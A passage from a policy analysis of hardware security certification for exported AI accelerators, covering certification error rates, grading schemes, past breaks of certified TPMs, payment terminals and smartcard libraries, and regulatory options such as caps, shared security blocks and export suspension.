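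Certifiers can withdraw approval later. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) includes procedures for handling newly discovered flaws and for revoking validations or moving them to a historical list. Withdrawal works well for government purchasing because agencies can stop buying a flawed module and replace the ones they have. It does less for export control. A regulator can block further shipments of a flawed accelerator, but chips already abroad stay there, and their owners may exploit the flaw once they learn of it.

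### One missed flaw among several products

Even a low rate of error can leave a regime with a weak product. Let p be the chance that a certified product has a serious flaw that evaluators missed, meaning one that brings its defeat cost far below the bar. If flaws occur independently in n products, the chance that at least one product has such a flaw is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 10%, the chance is 41% for five products and 65% for ten. The 10% figure is invented, but the earlier example shows how it could arise. Suppose 15% of chips have a serious flaw when they reach the laboratory, and evaluators miss two-thirds of these flaws and make vendors fix the rest. About 10% of certified chips will then have a serious flaw.

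Keeping the chance for ten products to 10% would require p to be about 1%. In the same example, each evaluation would then take about 133 person-weeks instead of 20 and cost $665,000 instead of $100,000. That is a small expense for a company selling billions of dollars' worth of accelerators, so cost alone doesn't justify a superficial evaluation. Finding enough qualified evaluators might be harder.

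An adversary must still find the flaw, and doesn't know which product has it. Suppose it searches each of the ten products for up to 100 person-weeks, for no more than $5 million in total. It would have an 86% chance of finding a flaw in any product that had one, and about a 60% chance of finding at least one across the list. It would then probably defeat the regime for half of the $10 million bar that all ten products were certified to meet.

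Shared components change these figures. If all ten products used the same security circuit and serious flaws occurred only there, the chance of at least one flawed product would be 10% instead of 65%, but any flaw in the circuit would affect all ten. The expected number of flawed products is one in both cases. A regulator could suspend a single product with an independent flaw and leave nine good ones on sale, but if the flaw were shared, there would be no good product to switch to.

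Most real lists would fall in between. Suppose the shared circuit has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and each product's own parts have a further 5.3% chance, so every product still has a 10% chance overall. The chance that at least one of ten products is flawed is then about 45%.

Sharing a circuit could also make flaws rarer, because vendors could pool their testing. Ten evaluations of 20 person-weeks each, all spent on one circuit, would miss the flaw in the earlier example less than 2% of the time. Whether vendors pool their testing this way depends on the certification rules. Under Common Criteria's composite evaluation, laboratories evaluate a base component once and reuse the result for products that contain it. Later evaluators receive a report on the attacks and tests the first team considered, so they can check how the parts fit together without repeating its work. This saves money,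 but ten certificates may then rest on a single search of the shared circuit, and a regulator who counted them as ten separate confirmations would be overconfident.

### Whether finer grades would help

Publishing each chip's estimated defeat cost would show which ones had barely passed. Economists have found several reasons why a certifier might prefer to reveal less.

One reason to issue only a pass or fail is profit. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, modelled a monopoly certifier that learns sellers' private information and decides how much of it to tell buyers. In a range of settings, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains. Sellers pay because they fear that buyers will otherwise group them with the worst. A private certifier that lived on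 vendors' fees might have this motive, though a government certifier does not.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. This might not happen among laboratories that test for a pass-fail certificate, because the regulator would decide what the certificate showed. The laboratories could compete on price, speed and perhaps leniency, but not on how much they told the public.

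Vague grades may also help keep a certifier honest. According to *Opacity and honest certification* (2013), when producers might bribe a certifier, some noise in what it discloses can preserve its credibility by making honest certification more attractive to high-quality producers. The result depends on which producers would offer bribes, but it is a reason for caution about exact scores, particularly if a slightly higher score would be worth a lot to a vendor.

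A certifier that wants only to inform the public can still have reason to use pass-fail grades, according to *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018). In the paper's model, each firm knows its own quality, decides whether to pay to apply, and is rewarded according to the quality the public believes it has. With exact grades, mediocre firms don't apply because certification would reveal that they are mediocre. With a pass-fail grade, more of them apply because they can share the reputation of better firms. The public then learns less about each applicant but learns something about more firms.

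They compared exact and pass-fail grades with an "honours" scheme, which gives ordinary firms a plain pass and the best firms an exact grade. If every level of quality is equally common, the public's average squared error is 2c³/3 with exact grades, 1/48 with the best pass-fail scheme and c³/6 with honours. Two values of c show how the ranking can change:

| Cost of applying (c) | Exact grades | Pass-fail | Honours |
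|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.0208 | 0.0002 |
| 0.4 | 0.0427 | 0.0208 | 0.0107 |

At the higher cost, only firms with quality above 0.8 apply for exact grades, and the public learns more from a pass than from the grades. At the lower cost, exact grades are far more informative than a pass. Honours grading does best at both costs, but Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that pass-fail can beat it when low quality is common and applying is expensive.

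This argument has little force if certification is compulsory, because a vendor that must certify every accelerator it exports can avoid a poor grade only by giving up the sale. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all 5 compulsory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, but the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. Five labels are a small sample, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) noted in a draft of *Coarse Grades* that governments may be more likely to make a label compulsory when quality is easy to measure, which a chip's robustness isn't. Their argument would also regain its force if certification were optional, for example as a way to earn looser export controls.

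Their model also fits chip security poorly because it measures a grading scheme by the public's average error across all firms, whereas a regulator of AI chips needs to know about the weakest. Honours grading gives exact information about the best products and groups the ordinary ones together. In the example with c at 0.4, a plain pass covers every firm between 0.4 and 0.8, which is where the weakest certified product would be. According to the 2014 draft, the model is also unsuitable when failing on one attribute is enough to fail the product, as with hazardous chemicals. This is often true of governance features, because strong physical protection achieves little if an attacker can get round the start-up checks.

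Finer grades might also encourage vendors to do better. A vendor gains nothing from exceeding a pass-fail standard, but it could at least advertise a higher grade. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that a certifier increases a seller's incentive to provide quality, though by less than fully informed buyers would. That incentive comes from buyers who prefer higher quality. Customers have little reason to pay for governance features, so the pressure to improve them would have to come mainly from regulators and bad publicity.

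Public grades would help smugglers find the certified chip that is easiest to defeat, but they would mostly help small smugglers. Suppose it costs $200,000 to test the chips and find the weakest. A published ranking would save a smuggler with 500 chips $400 per chip, but would save a ring with 10,000 chips only $20 per chip. Keeping the grades secret therefore does little to stop a large ring, and less to stop a state, which would do its own testing anyway. A low grade might persuade more people to look for a way to defeat a chip, but it would not show them how, whereas online videos showed thieves how to steal Hyundais and Kias.

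Regulators could avoid most of this problem by keeping the grades confidential. Common Criteria evaluators already submit a technical report with their verdict and reasons to the authority that runs the scheme. A chip regulator could require that report to include an estimated defeat cost, and publish only the pass. It would then know that a chip that costs $11 million to defeat needs more inspections than one that costs $200 million to defeat. Vendors would also have less reason to fear a mediocre grade, which would ease the participation problem that Harbaugh and Rasmusen describe.

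Private grades also have drawbacks. Outside researchers could not check them, and a vendor could lobby against a low grade without the public knowing about it. A foreign intelligence service might steal the whole list. The regulator's actions could also reveal the grades, since vendors and their customers would notice if inspectors kept visiting the buyers of one chip. Limited sharing might avoid some of these problems. Composite evaluators, for example, already receive a report on a base component that gives another laboratory enough detail to judge the product without making that detail public.

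## How far certified products have differed under attack

The fairest way to compare the robustness of certified products is to attack them all the same way. Researchers have done this with trusted platform modules (TPMs), which store a computer's secret keys and sign statements about its software. A TPM does much the same job as the attestation hardware in an accelerator.

### Trusted platform modules from four vendors

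*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the time a TPM takes to sign a message reveals its secret key. It compared separate chips from STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Nuvoton with Intel's TPM, which is firmware running on its own small processor.

| TPM | Attacker's access | Signatures needed | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics | Administrator | 39,980 | 80 minutes | Key recovered |
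| Intel | Administrator | 1,248 | 4 minutes | Key recovered |
| Intel | Ordinary user | 15,042 | 18 minutes | Key recovered |
| Intel | Local network | 44,032 | About 5 hours | Key recovered |
| Infineon | Administrator | – | – | Uneven timing, no key recovered |
| Nuvoton | Administrator | – | – | Constant timing, no key recovered |

A smuggler who owns the machine has administrator access, so the first two rows matter most for export controls. A smuggler who recovered an attestation key could use it to answer location checks from another device.

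The STMicroelectronics chip had a Common Criteria certificate at level EAL4+ and a FIPS 140-2 validation at level 2. Its protection profile explicitly required resistance to timing attacks, so the chip failed at something its evaluators should have tested. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) found 58 Common Criteria certificates for TPMs that follow the current specification, TPM 2.0, all at EAL4+, so the chip's level did not distinguish it from its competitors. With FIPS validations included, Infineon and STMicroelectronics each had 30 certificates and Nuvoton had 23.

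Intel's TPM was the easiest to defeat, and Intel's firmware TPMs still had no certificate under either scheme when Svenda and colleagues checked. Defeating the certified STMicroelectronics chip took 32 times as many signatures, but the attack still needed only 80 minutes of machine time, which would be unlikely to deter someone smuggling accelerators worth tens of thousands of dollars each.

Each TPM has its own key, so an attacker has to repeat the work on every unit. Attacking 10,000 STMicroelectronics chips one after another would take about 18 months. But each chip sits in its own computer, so an attacker who controlled all the computers could attack all the chips at once. The repeat cost m would then be small despite the separate keys. The development cost F has also fallen for later attackers, because Moghimi and colleagues published their tools.

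STMicroelectronics supplied a new version within four months, and Moghimi and colleagues confirmed that it resisted their attack. Intel issued a firmware update about nine months after the researchers reported the flaw.

The apparent ranking of the vendors did not last. Svenda and colleagues collected data from 78 TPM versions by six vendors and found previously unreported timing leaks in several Nuvoton products. It is unclear whether these leaks affect the version that passed the earlier test, but a buyer who switched to Nuvoton because of that test could still have ended up with a leaky TPM. Certain older Intel versions were weaker than previously reported, because an attacker could work out the key from only nine signatures, without timing measurements. Updating the firmware did not fully solve this, because anyone who had kept old signatures could still use them to work out the key.

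Robustness therefore varied among versions from the same vendor as well as between vendors. A regulator who relied on a vendor's reputation, or on one test of one version, could easily misjudge which product was weakest.

### Two approved payment terminals

A shop's PIN terminal reads a customer's bank card and PIN. Like a governance feature, it has to work even when the person holding it is dishonest. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) attacked two models widely used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme.

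Visa had approved both terminals. Its rules required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions: defeating the tamper detection had to cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or planting a PIN-stealing device had to cost that much, take more than ten hours or be detectable. Drimer and colleagues found that neither terminal met any of these conditions. They bought two of each model online for under $20 apiece and defeated both models with everyday items and simple electronics. With practice, the physical work took minutes. They also recorded a journalist's card details and PIN in a London shop, with the owner's consent, without triggering the terminal's alarm.

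The two terminals had different protections, but both could be defeated cheaply. Only the Ingenico had a sensor mesh to detect drilling from behind. The Dione's keypad and main processor were sealed together, which made keystrokes harder to capture. But both left the connection to the customer's card poorly protected, so an attacker could ignore the stronger parts. A regulator who counted protective measures could have ranked the Ingenico well ahead without learning anything about the cheapest way to defeat it.

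Both terminals appeared to protect the banks' and shops' own secrets well. Customers stood to lose from a stolen PIN but did not choose the terminal, just as the public stands to lose from diverted chips but does not choose the chips.

APACS, the British banks' trade association, argued that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods. The demonstration in a working shop is good evidence that the attack was practical. APACS could still have been right that most criminals would use other methods, just as a smuggler might rent computing power instead of attacking a chip.

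The banks also made the attack easier by issuing cards that could not encrypt the PIN, saving perhaps $1 on each of 70 million cards. Cards that could encrypt it would have protected the PIN from a passive eavesdropper without any change to the terminal. Drimer and colleagues doubted that any compact, cheap terminal could meet the official requirements, so competing models may have been no stronger.

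APACS also described the Ingenico terminal as "Common Criteria evaluated", but the terminal had never gone through Common Criteria certification, in which a government body oversees the laboratory's work. APACS had approved it based on a secret report from a laboratory that APACS refused to name.

### One flawed component in many products

The TPMs and terminals came from competing vendors, but certified products often share parts. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how an Infineon software library generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method. Someone who knew only a chip's public key could work out its secret key, given enough computing power. CRoCS, a research group involved in the discovery, reports on its page *ROCA* that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and at Common Criteria level EAL5+. The affected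 products included other vendors' security tokens and chips that computers used to check their software at start-up.

The work needed to exploit ROCA depended heavily on key length. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* reports the researchers' estimates that one processor would need under 45 days for a 1,024-bit key and about 50 years for a 2,048-bit key. If processor time cost $0.05 an hour (an invented price), an attacker would pay about $54 for the shorter key and $21,900 for the longer one. With 600 processors, the longer key would take a month. SecurityWeek's *Experts Find Faster Way to Exploit Infineon Chip Crypto Flaw* reports that other researchers soon found a faster method, which made these estimates too high.

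On these figures, the shorter key would offer almost no protection against a smuggler. The longer key would cost more to break than the $10,400 mark-up per chip in one resale that Epoch AI described, but less than the $26,500 mark-up in another. The same flaw could therefore leave one product nearly useless against smugglers and another just about adequate.

Finding the affected products was difficult. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that reads certification documents and matches products to public records of vulnerabilities. The tool linked ROCA directly to 16 Common Criteria certificates and found another 119 that referred to those products, though not all 119 products were necessarily vulnerable. *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of such references, found that almost all of them reflect a strong link between products. Indirect references are less reliable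 because a product may use only some of a component's functions.

Estonia's identity cards were among the affected products. An Austrian company's incident memo went to all EU members in June 2017, but it named two products that another firm had built on Infineon's chips and did not name Infineon. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were vulnerable until September, shortly before municipal elections with online voting. The cards used a different certified chip with the same library, so even someone who followed the references from the products in the memo would probably have missed the cards. A chip regulator could have the same trouble if a flaw in one accelerator came from a part that other vendors had also bought.

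EUCLEAK, a later flaw in Infineon products, also went undetected through 14 years and 80 Common Criteria evaluations, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes it as a subtle leak in the chip inside the YubiKey 5, a login security key, and in many other products. The researcher who found it used equipment worth €11,000 and needed physical access to the device. An attacker who used the same equipment on 10,000 devices would spend only about €1 per device on it, so the main burden would be the time each device takes.

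Products that share a certified component can still differ in robustness. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified smartcard, the Athena IDProtect, that used a certified cryptographic library from Atmel. The library offered a secure set of functions and a faster set without the same protection. The card's designers had probably used the fast functions by mistake. Another card with the same library could have avoided the flaw by using the secure functions.

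### Vulnerabilities across certified products

These cases are all failures, so they can't show how common failure is. Janovsky and colleagues used a tool to search for known vulnerabilities across the whole Common Criteria catalogue. They found at least one for 88 of the 1,631 products with active certificates (5.4%) and 274 of the 3,725 with archived ones (7.4%). In a check of 100 certificates with matches, 89% of the matches were correct.

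The true proportions are probably higher, because many flaws never enter the public database the tool searches. Smartcard makers rarely report flaws there. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct vulnerabilities for all certified smartcards, one of them ROCA, and left smartcards out of their further analysis. This gap matters for accelerators because they, like smartcards, have to keep secrets from whoever holds them.

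About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date. The other 41% were already public, but evaluators didn't necessarily overlook them, since the certified version may have included a fix.

Higher assurance levels went with less severe vulnerabilities, but hardly with fewer of them. Janovsky and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two rankings are unrelated:

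| Certification requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Level of vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |

The −0.02 was not statistically significant. Squaring the −0.28 suggests the overall level accounts for only about 8% of the variation in severity rankings. Even that link may not be causal, because vendors who seek a high level may make different kinds of products or take more care anyway. Average severity is also an imperfect guide for export controls, since one severe flaw may be enough to defeat a chip.

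Certificates also seemed slow to change after flaws were discovered. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year, probably because someone had ended them early. Only two of the products they covered had a publicly known vulnerability. The researchers also examined 25 updates made to certified products after a flaw was discovered. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product, switched off by default, and changed the instructions so that users would keep it off. That might protect a customer who wants security, but a smuggler could switch the feature on.

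*Chain of trust* found that some vendors had narrowed the scope of certification after vulnerabilities were discovered, instead of fixing the flaws and certifying the product again. A certified network camera also had a limited scope, since its evaluation treated the network it was connected to as trusted.

### When every vendor depends on the same secrets

In the TPM and terminal cases, a flaw in one vendor's product did not weaken competitors' products. DVD copy protection worked differently. The Content Scramble System, introduced around 1996, encrypted films on commercial DVDs, and the DVD Copy Control Association licensed it to player manufacturers. Customers expected any licensed player to play any disc, so each disc had to work with every licensed player's keys.

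One licensed DVD player protected its key poorly, which helped outsiders expose the whole encryption system. In October 1999 the program DeCSS appeared on an internet mailing list. It let people decrypt commercial DVDs without a licensed player, and each additional disc took almost no effort. A company that had protected its own player's key carefully could not prevent this, because DeCSS decrypted the same discs.

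The system had other weaknesses besides the leaked key. Its encryption keys were 40 bits long, which allowed only about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and the encryption method was poor. Attackers might well have broken the system without help from a careless licensee. The case therefore shows how a single failure can spread, but not how long the system would have lasted if every player had been well made.

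Legal action did not restore the secret. The DVD Copy Control Association filed numerous lawsuits, and Norwegian prosecutors tried Jon Lech Johansen, the one known author of DeCSS, but he was acquitted. The system's successor, AACS, had stronger encryption and a way to revoke compromised keys, which could stop a stolen key from opening new discs but not discs that people already owned.

Accelerators can avoid this structure if every chip has its own attestation key, because a stolen key then works only for the chip it came from. Each vendor also has a master key that certifies its chips' keys. An attacker who stole it could create convincing fake identities for that vendor's products, but a verifier would still reject a fake identity for another vendor's chip.

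The difference can be large. Suppose ten vendors have equal sales and each has an independent 10% chance of losing a secret. The chance that at least one does is about 65%. If they all depend on the same secret, any loss exposes the whole regime. If each has a separate secret, on average only 10% of chips are exposed.

That may be enough for an adversary. If the ten vendors export a million chips a year, a single vendor's share is 100,000, far more than most smugglers could use. Separate keys protect the competitors' chips, but they protect the regime only if the adversary can't get or use enough of the exposed chips.

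A shared flaw such as ROCA falls between these cases. The affected Infineon chips had different keys, so an attacker had to compute each one separately. Short keys took so little computation that this hardly mattered, but long keys still took a substantial amount. Separate keys therefore limit the damage most when each one is hard to recover.

### Which products researchers attack

Products with published breaks may simply have had more attention. Suppose chips A and B each have a flaw that takes an average of 50 person-weeks to find. If researchers spend 100 person-weeks on A and 10 on B, the chance that they find only A's flaw is:

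P(A only) = (1 − e^(−100/50)) × e^(−10/50) ≈ 71%

The chance that they find only B's is about 2%. Readers of the published research would probably conclude that B was stronger, even though the two chips were equally weak.

Companies had offered more than 200 types of payment terminal for sale in Europe, and Drimer and colleagues believed theirs was the first open evaluation of any. They chose leading products and could buy samples cheaply. Their results are strong evidence that Visa's approval did not guarantee the stated level of protection, but they give no reason to prefer any of the other 200 or so models.

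Ease of access can also decide what researchers study. To attack the chip in Google's Titan security key, researchers first worked on smartcards from the same chip maker, NXP, because the cards used similar cryptography and gave them more control. They found the cards partly by reading certification reports. Janovsky and colleagues later identified 15 more certificates that referred to the vulnerable library, mostly for electronic passports. Those passports had been missed partly because finding them required tracing their connection to the library, so their absence from the original list did not show that they were safe.

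The TPM comparison is less affected by this bias because Moghimi and colleagues applied the same test to all four vendors, but it covered only one kind of weakness in a few versions. Publication can also change the ranking, since a vendor may fix its product while similar flaws in competitors' products remain undiscovered. The updated STMicroelectronics chip had at least passed a test designed around its earlier failure.

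There is also bias in the other direction. Evaluators may have stopped many weak products before they reached the market, and lists of broken certified products omit those successes. State agencies may have found flaws in certified products and kept them secret. A regulator therefore can't use published breaks to determine how much certification improves security overall.

None of these tests compared accelerators. Intel and AMD make accelerators as well as processors with firmware TPMs, but the hardware and code may differ, so a TPM result may not apply to an accelerator. The TPM results also don't show how either company compares with Nvidia, or whether a Google TPU accelerator would be harder to defeat.

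Accelerators are also harder for outsiders to study. At $30,000 per chip, destroying five samples in a laboratory would cost $150,000, while Drimer and colleagues bought four payment terminals for under $80. Researchers can rent many accelerators and test the functions that customers can reach, but a cloud company won't let them open the chip. Outsiders may have no samples of the accelerators that Google and Amazon keep for themselves, so a lack of published physical attacks on those chips would be weak evidence that they are robust.

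A fair ranking would need one team, or several teams following the same plan, to attack every vendor's attestation and governance features and test each chip generation separately. They would have to report the development cost, the repeat cost per chip and how many chips they destroyed. They would also have to report how long they spent on chips they failed to defeat, because a short search that finds nothing is weak evidence of strength.

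## Ways to keep one weak product from setting the limit

A weak chip sets the limit only if adversaries can get enough of it. A regulator can make that harder by refusing to certify the chip, restricting where its vendor may sell it or how many, having vendors replace the weak part, or stopping sales once somebody has defeated it. The three-chip example helps to compare these responses. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each B costs $400 to defeat, each C $1,500 and each A $7,000, however many chips the adversary wants.

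### A higher common bar

A pass mark of $5,000 per chip would remove B and C from the list. An adversary who wanted 10,000 chips would then pay $70 million instead of $4 million. The pass mark works whatever smugglers know or prefer, because no easy certified chip is left.

The main drawback is delay. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that vendors might need one to four years to build new security hardware into all the leading accelerators. Using Epoch AI's data, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to displace older chips in the most advanced AI work. On those estimates, a bar that required new hardware would take roughly four to eight years to have its full effect. Software and firmware changes are faster, but they rely on whatever protection the chip already has.

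A regulator could also set a requirement too strict for any vendor to meet. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale held the top FIPS 140 security rating, all from IBM or Private Machines. Those devices protect cryptographic keys. An accelerator gives off much more heat than they do, so it is harder to seal in a protective enclosure.

Vendors know that a government is unlikely to ban a product that many of its allies depend on, so the vendor of a weak but popular chip has a strong reason to lobby for a lower standard, and some chance of success. If the regulator sets the standard just low enough for that chip to pass, the regime will be no stronger than before.

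### Grades tied to export permissions

Graded certification would let a regulator allow sales of B only where diversion is riskier for the buyer. Suppose Commerce wants each diverted chip to cost the buyer $8,000 on average, including losses from getting caught, and a buyer who is caught loses $20,000 in future profits per diverted chip. The table shows how often officials would have to trace a diversion to the buyer.

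| Chip | Defeat cost | Chance of tracing needed |
|---|---|---|
| B | $400 | 38% |
| C | $1,500 | 32.5% |
| A | $7,000 | 5% |

Commerce could allow sales of A almost anywhere and limit B to established companies in countries where inspectors have good access. Avellar's suggestion to combine timing checks with inspections fits this approach, because inspectors could visit B's buyers more often. But no inspection rate would make B safe to sell to a front company with almost nothing to lose.

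Grading also gives vendors a better reason to invest. A's vendor would no longer share the benefit of its stronger chip with B's vendor. B's vendor would have to improve its own chip to get the same customers.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* proposes a different kind of tier, in which the chips whose compromise would do the most harm get the most assurance, and neutral third parties verify them. The two kinds could be combined. A slow chip that costs $400 to defeat is less dangerous than a fast one that costs the same to defeat, so export permissions should depend on computing power as well as robustness.

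Grading fails most seriously when a high grade is wrong. Commerce would have allowed the chip into the riskiest countries because it trusted the grade, so a missed flaw could do more harm than under a uniform rule. Vendors would also press harder for good grades, since each higher grade would bring more sales. And smugglers could buy B in a low-risk country and ship it elsewhere. Much diversion already happens this way.

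### Caps on less robust chips

A cap on exports limits how many weak chips an adversary can obtain. A buyer who can divert 10,000 of B spends $4 million on defeating them. If only 5,000 are obtainable, the other 5,000 must be the next weakest chip, C:

5,000 × $400 + 5,000 × $1,500 = $9.5 million

The average defeat cost rises from $400 to $950, but no single figure describes the regime's strength any longer. The first 5,000 chips cost $400 each and every one after that costs $1,500. The regime now has a rising cost schedule, and a second cap, on C, would add another step:

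| Chips wanted | No cap | 5,000 of B obtainable | 5,000 each of B and C obtainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| 10,000 | $4 million | $9.5 million | $9.5 million |
| 20,000 | $8 million | $24.5 million | $79.5 million |

Caps therefore do most against large adversaries and nothing against one who needs only 1,000 chips. (If each attack also had a development cost, a buyer might skip B and use C alone, as in the earlier example of a shortage.)

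Higher costs don't necessarily stop smuggling. The earlier smuggler, with a $10,000 margin per chip, would still profit from all three products. But if C and A each cost $12,000 to defeat, the smuggler would stop after 5,000 units of B. A cap works best in this situation, where it limits how much computing power is smuggled even though nobody has fixed the weak chip.

An export cap would mostly burden honest customers. Suppose buyers abroad want 200,000 of B a year and smugglers could get one in ten. Limiting smugglers to 5,000 a year would mean capping exports at 50,000. That would block 150,000 sales, 135,000 of them to customers who would not have diverted the chips. At $15,000 per chip, the vendor would lose $2.25 billion in sales a year, although some of those customers might buy a stronger chip instead.

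An annual cap also lets the number of weak chips abroad keep growing. If smugglers can obtain 5,000 a year, they can have 15,000 after three years. Buyers could easily evade a per-buyer cap by using shell companies, so the limit should cover all units of the product in a country or region. It should also cover every model that shares the weakness, or a vendor could get a new allowance by renaming the chip.

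Commerce already licenses chip exports in specific quantities. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent, but none had shipped by then. A cap based on robustness would need similar records, plus an estimate of how many chips smugglers could obtain.

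### A shared security component

Another response is to put the same well-tested security block in every vendor's chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia jointly developed Caliptra, an open-source design for such a block. It holds a chip's identity secrets, takes fingerprints of the firmware as it loads and signs attestations. The four companies don't necessarily include it in all their accelerators. OpenTitan, managed by the non-profit lowRISC, is a similar open design that manufacturers can also produce as a separate chip.

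A shared block could replace the weakest in-house designs, so small vendors would not have to develop their own. An open design also lets outsiders look for mistakes and hidden backdoors. Petrie and Aarne suggest that inspectors compare physical scans of randomly chosen chips with the published design to check whether the factory followed it.

But a flaw in the shared block would affect every vendor at once, as the ROCA flaw affected products that used Infineon's library. Suppose again that ten vendors have equal sales and that their separate designs each have an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw. If they share one design instead, its chance of a serious flaw is p.

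| | Separate designs | Shared block |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one vendor's chips are exposed | 65% | p |
| Expected share of all chips exposed | 10% | p |

If p is below 10%, sharing reduces both the chance that an adversary finds any weak product and the average number of chips exposed. If p is between 10% and 65%, sharing still reduces that chance but exposes more chips on average. Separate designs offer little protection against an adversary who needs only one vendor's chips, because a weakness in any of the ten is enough. The weakest-product claim therefore supports sharing, provided that the vendors test the shared block much more thoroughly than they would have tested their own.

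Vendors' actual sales are unequal, which weakens the case against a shared block. If Nvidia made 80% of exported accelerators, a flaw in its own design would already expose that 80%, and a flaw in a shared block would add at most the other 20%. The harder problem would come after someone found a flaw in the shared block, when the regulator might have to choose between stopping all exports and allowing sales of chips it knew to be weak.

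Sharing a security block also leaves many differences between products. Each vendor still has to connect the block to the rest of its chip, write its own firmware and decide how much physical protection to add. A vendor that does this badly can end up with a weak product even if the block is excellent, as happened with a certified smartcard whose designers used the wrong functions of a certified library. A certifier would therefore need to test the whole accelerator even if it had already approved Caliptra.

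Vendors could reduce the risk of a common flaw by putting several security designs in each chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across an accelerator. Each block would stop an essential operation unless the block had recently received a valid licence. A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. Some blocks would use different cryptography or none, so that no single flaw would unlock the whole chip.

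Combining several designs in one chip makes it more expensive to defeat, whereas using different designs across vendors lets the adversary choose the cheapest. If three vendors use designs that cost $400, $1,500 and $7,000 to defeat, the adversary pays $400. If one chip contains all three and the adversary must defeat every one to use it, the total is $8,900. This is a major advantage in theory, but Petrie's proposal is for an off-switch, which goes well beyond a location check and would need new chips. The designs could also fail together if they relied on the same authority to issue licences. Petrie suggests separate licensing keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would not unlock them all.

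Petrie and Aarne describe a smaller version, in which three security processors from different manufacturers check one another's results and vote. If each has an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that an adversary can control a majority is 2.8%. Requiring all three to agree would cut this to 0.1%, but then any one of them could stop the chip from working. Petrie and Aarne warn that even with majority voting, using several manufacturers may make it more likely that a compromised processor could sabotage the chip.

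### Suspending a defeated product

A regulator that can't predict which chip will prove weak can still suspend a chip's exports once somebody defeats its security. Honest vendors would face no extra burden until then. The threat of suspension would give vendors a reason to look for flaws early and have a fix ready.

A suspension achieves more the sooner it comes. Suppose a vendor has exported 20,000 chips a month for two years, and smugglers can eventually obtain one in ten, or 48,000. If the vendor would have sold the chip for another year, an immediate suspension prevents smugglers from obtaining 24,000 more, a third of the 72,000 they could otherwise have obtained. If officials learn of the attack six months late, the suspension keeps only 12,000 from them, or a sixth.

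Officials may never learn of an attack that a state developed for its own use. A vendor that discovers a flaw may also keep quiet if reporting it would halt its sales. The rules could reduce this incentive by giving vendors time to issue a fix if they report a flaw promptly, and suspending them immediately if they hide one. But a grace period also gives smugglers time to order the flawed chips.

The regulator needs to decide in advance what counts as a defeat. A researcher who spends months opening one chip has not shown that anyone can free 10,000 of them. A sensible trigger would be credible evidence that the cost of defeating the chip at a stated scale had fallen below the pass mark. Without a defined trigger, competitors would have an incentive to exaggerate flaws in each other's products, and the government might hesitate to suspend the market leader over a flaw that would have stopped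 a smaller vendor's sales immediately.

### What the Chip Security Act would allow

Congress had not published the final text by early December 2026, so the June amendment is the best guide to the individual clauses. However, Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers circulated revised wording in November.

The amendment would let the Secretary of Commerce require mechanisms that "vary by geographical region and by party", taking account of national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion, but it doesn't mention variation by product. If "party" includes vendors as well as buyers, which seems a natural reading for a rule about exports, Commerce could require a vendor with a weak chip to undergo audits on top of location checks. It could also require the same of every buyer in a high-risk region. A vendor with one strong chip and one weak chip would be harder to handle, because Commerce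 would want different rules for two products from the same party. It might rely instead on its power to decide which mechanisms, or combinations of them, give significant confidence that nobody has diverted a product.

| Response | Nearest provision in the June amendment |
|---|---|
| Higher common bar | Commerce may later require "enhanced" mechanisms on newly exported chips |
| Grades tied to permissions | Commerce's reports must include any recommendations for more flexible export rules for chips with the required mechanisms |
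| Caps | No specific provision, but Commerce may keep a record of each chip's location and user |
| Shared component | Commerce must develop incentives for industry-wide adoption of mechanisms, without choosing a common design |
| Suspension | No specific provision, but Commerce may require reports when a mechanism fails or someone tampers with a chip |

The amendment expressly preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under existing export-control law, and caps and suspensions would probably depend on them. The provision on flexible export rules comes close to a grading scheme, because the initial report covers chips with basic mechanisms and later reports cover chips with enhanced mechanisms. But Commerce would only have to report any recommendations, and it could treat all chips within each group alike.

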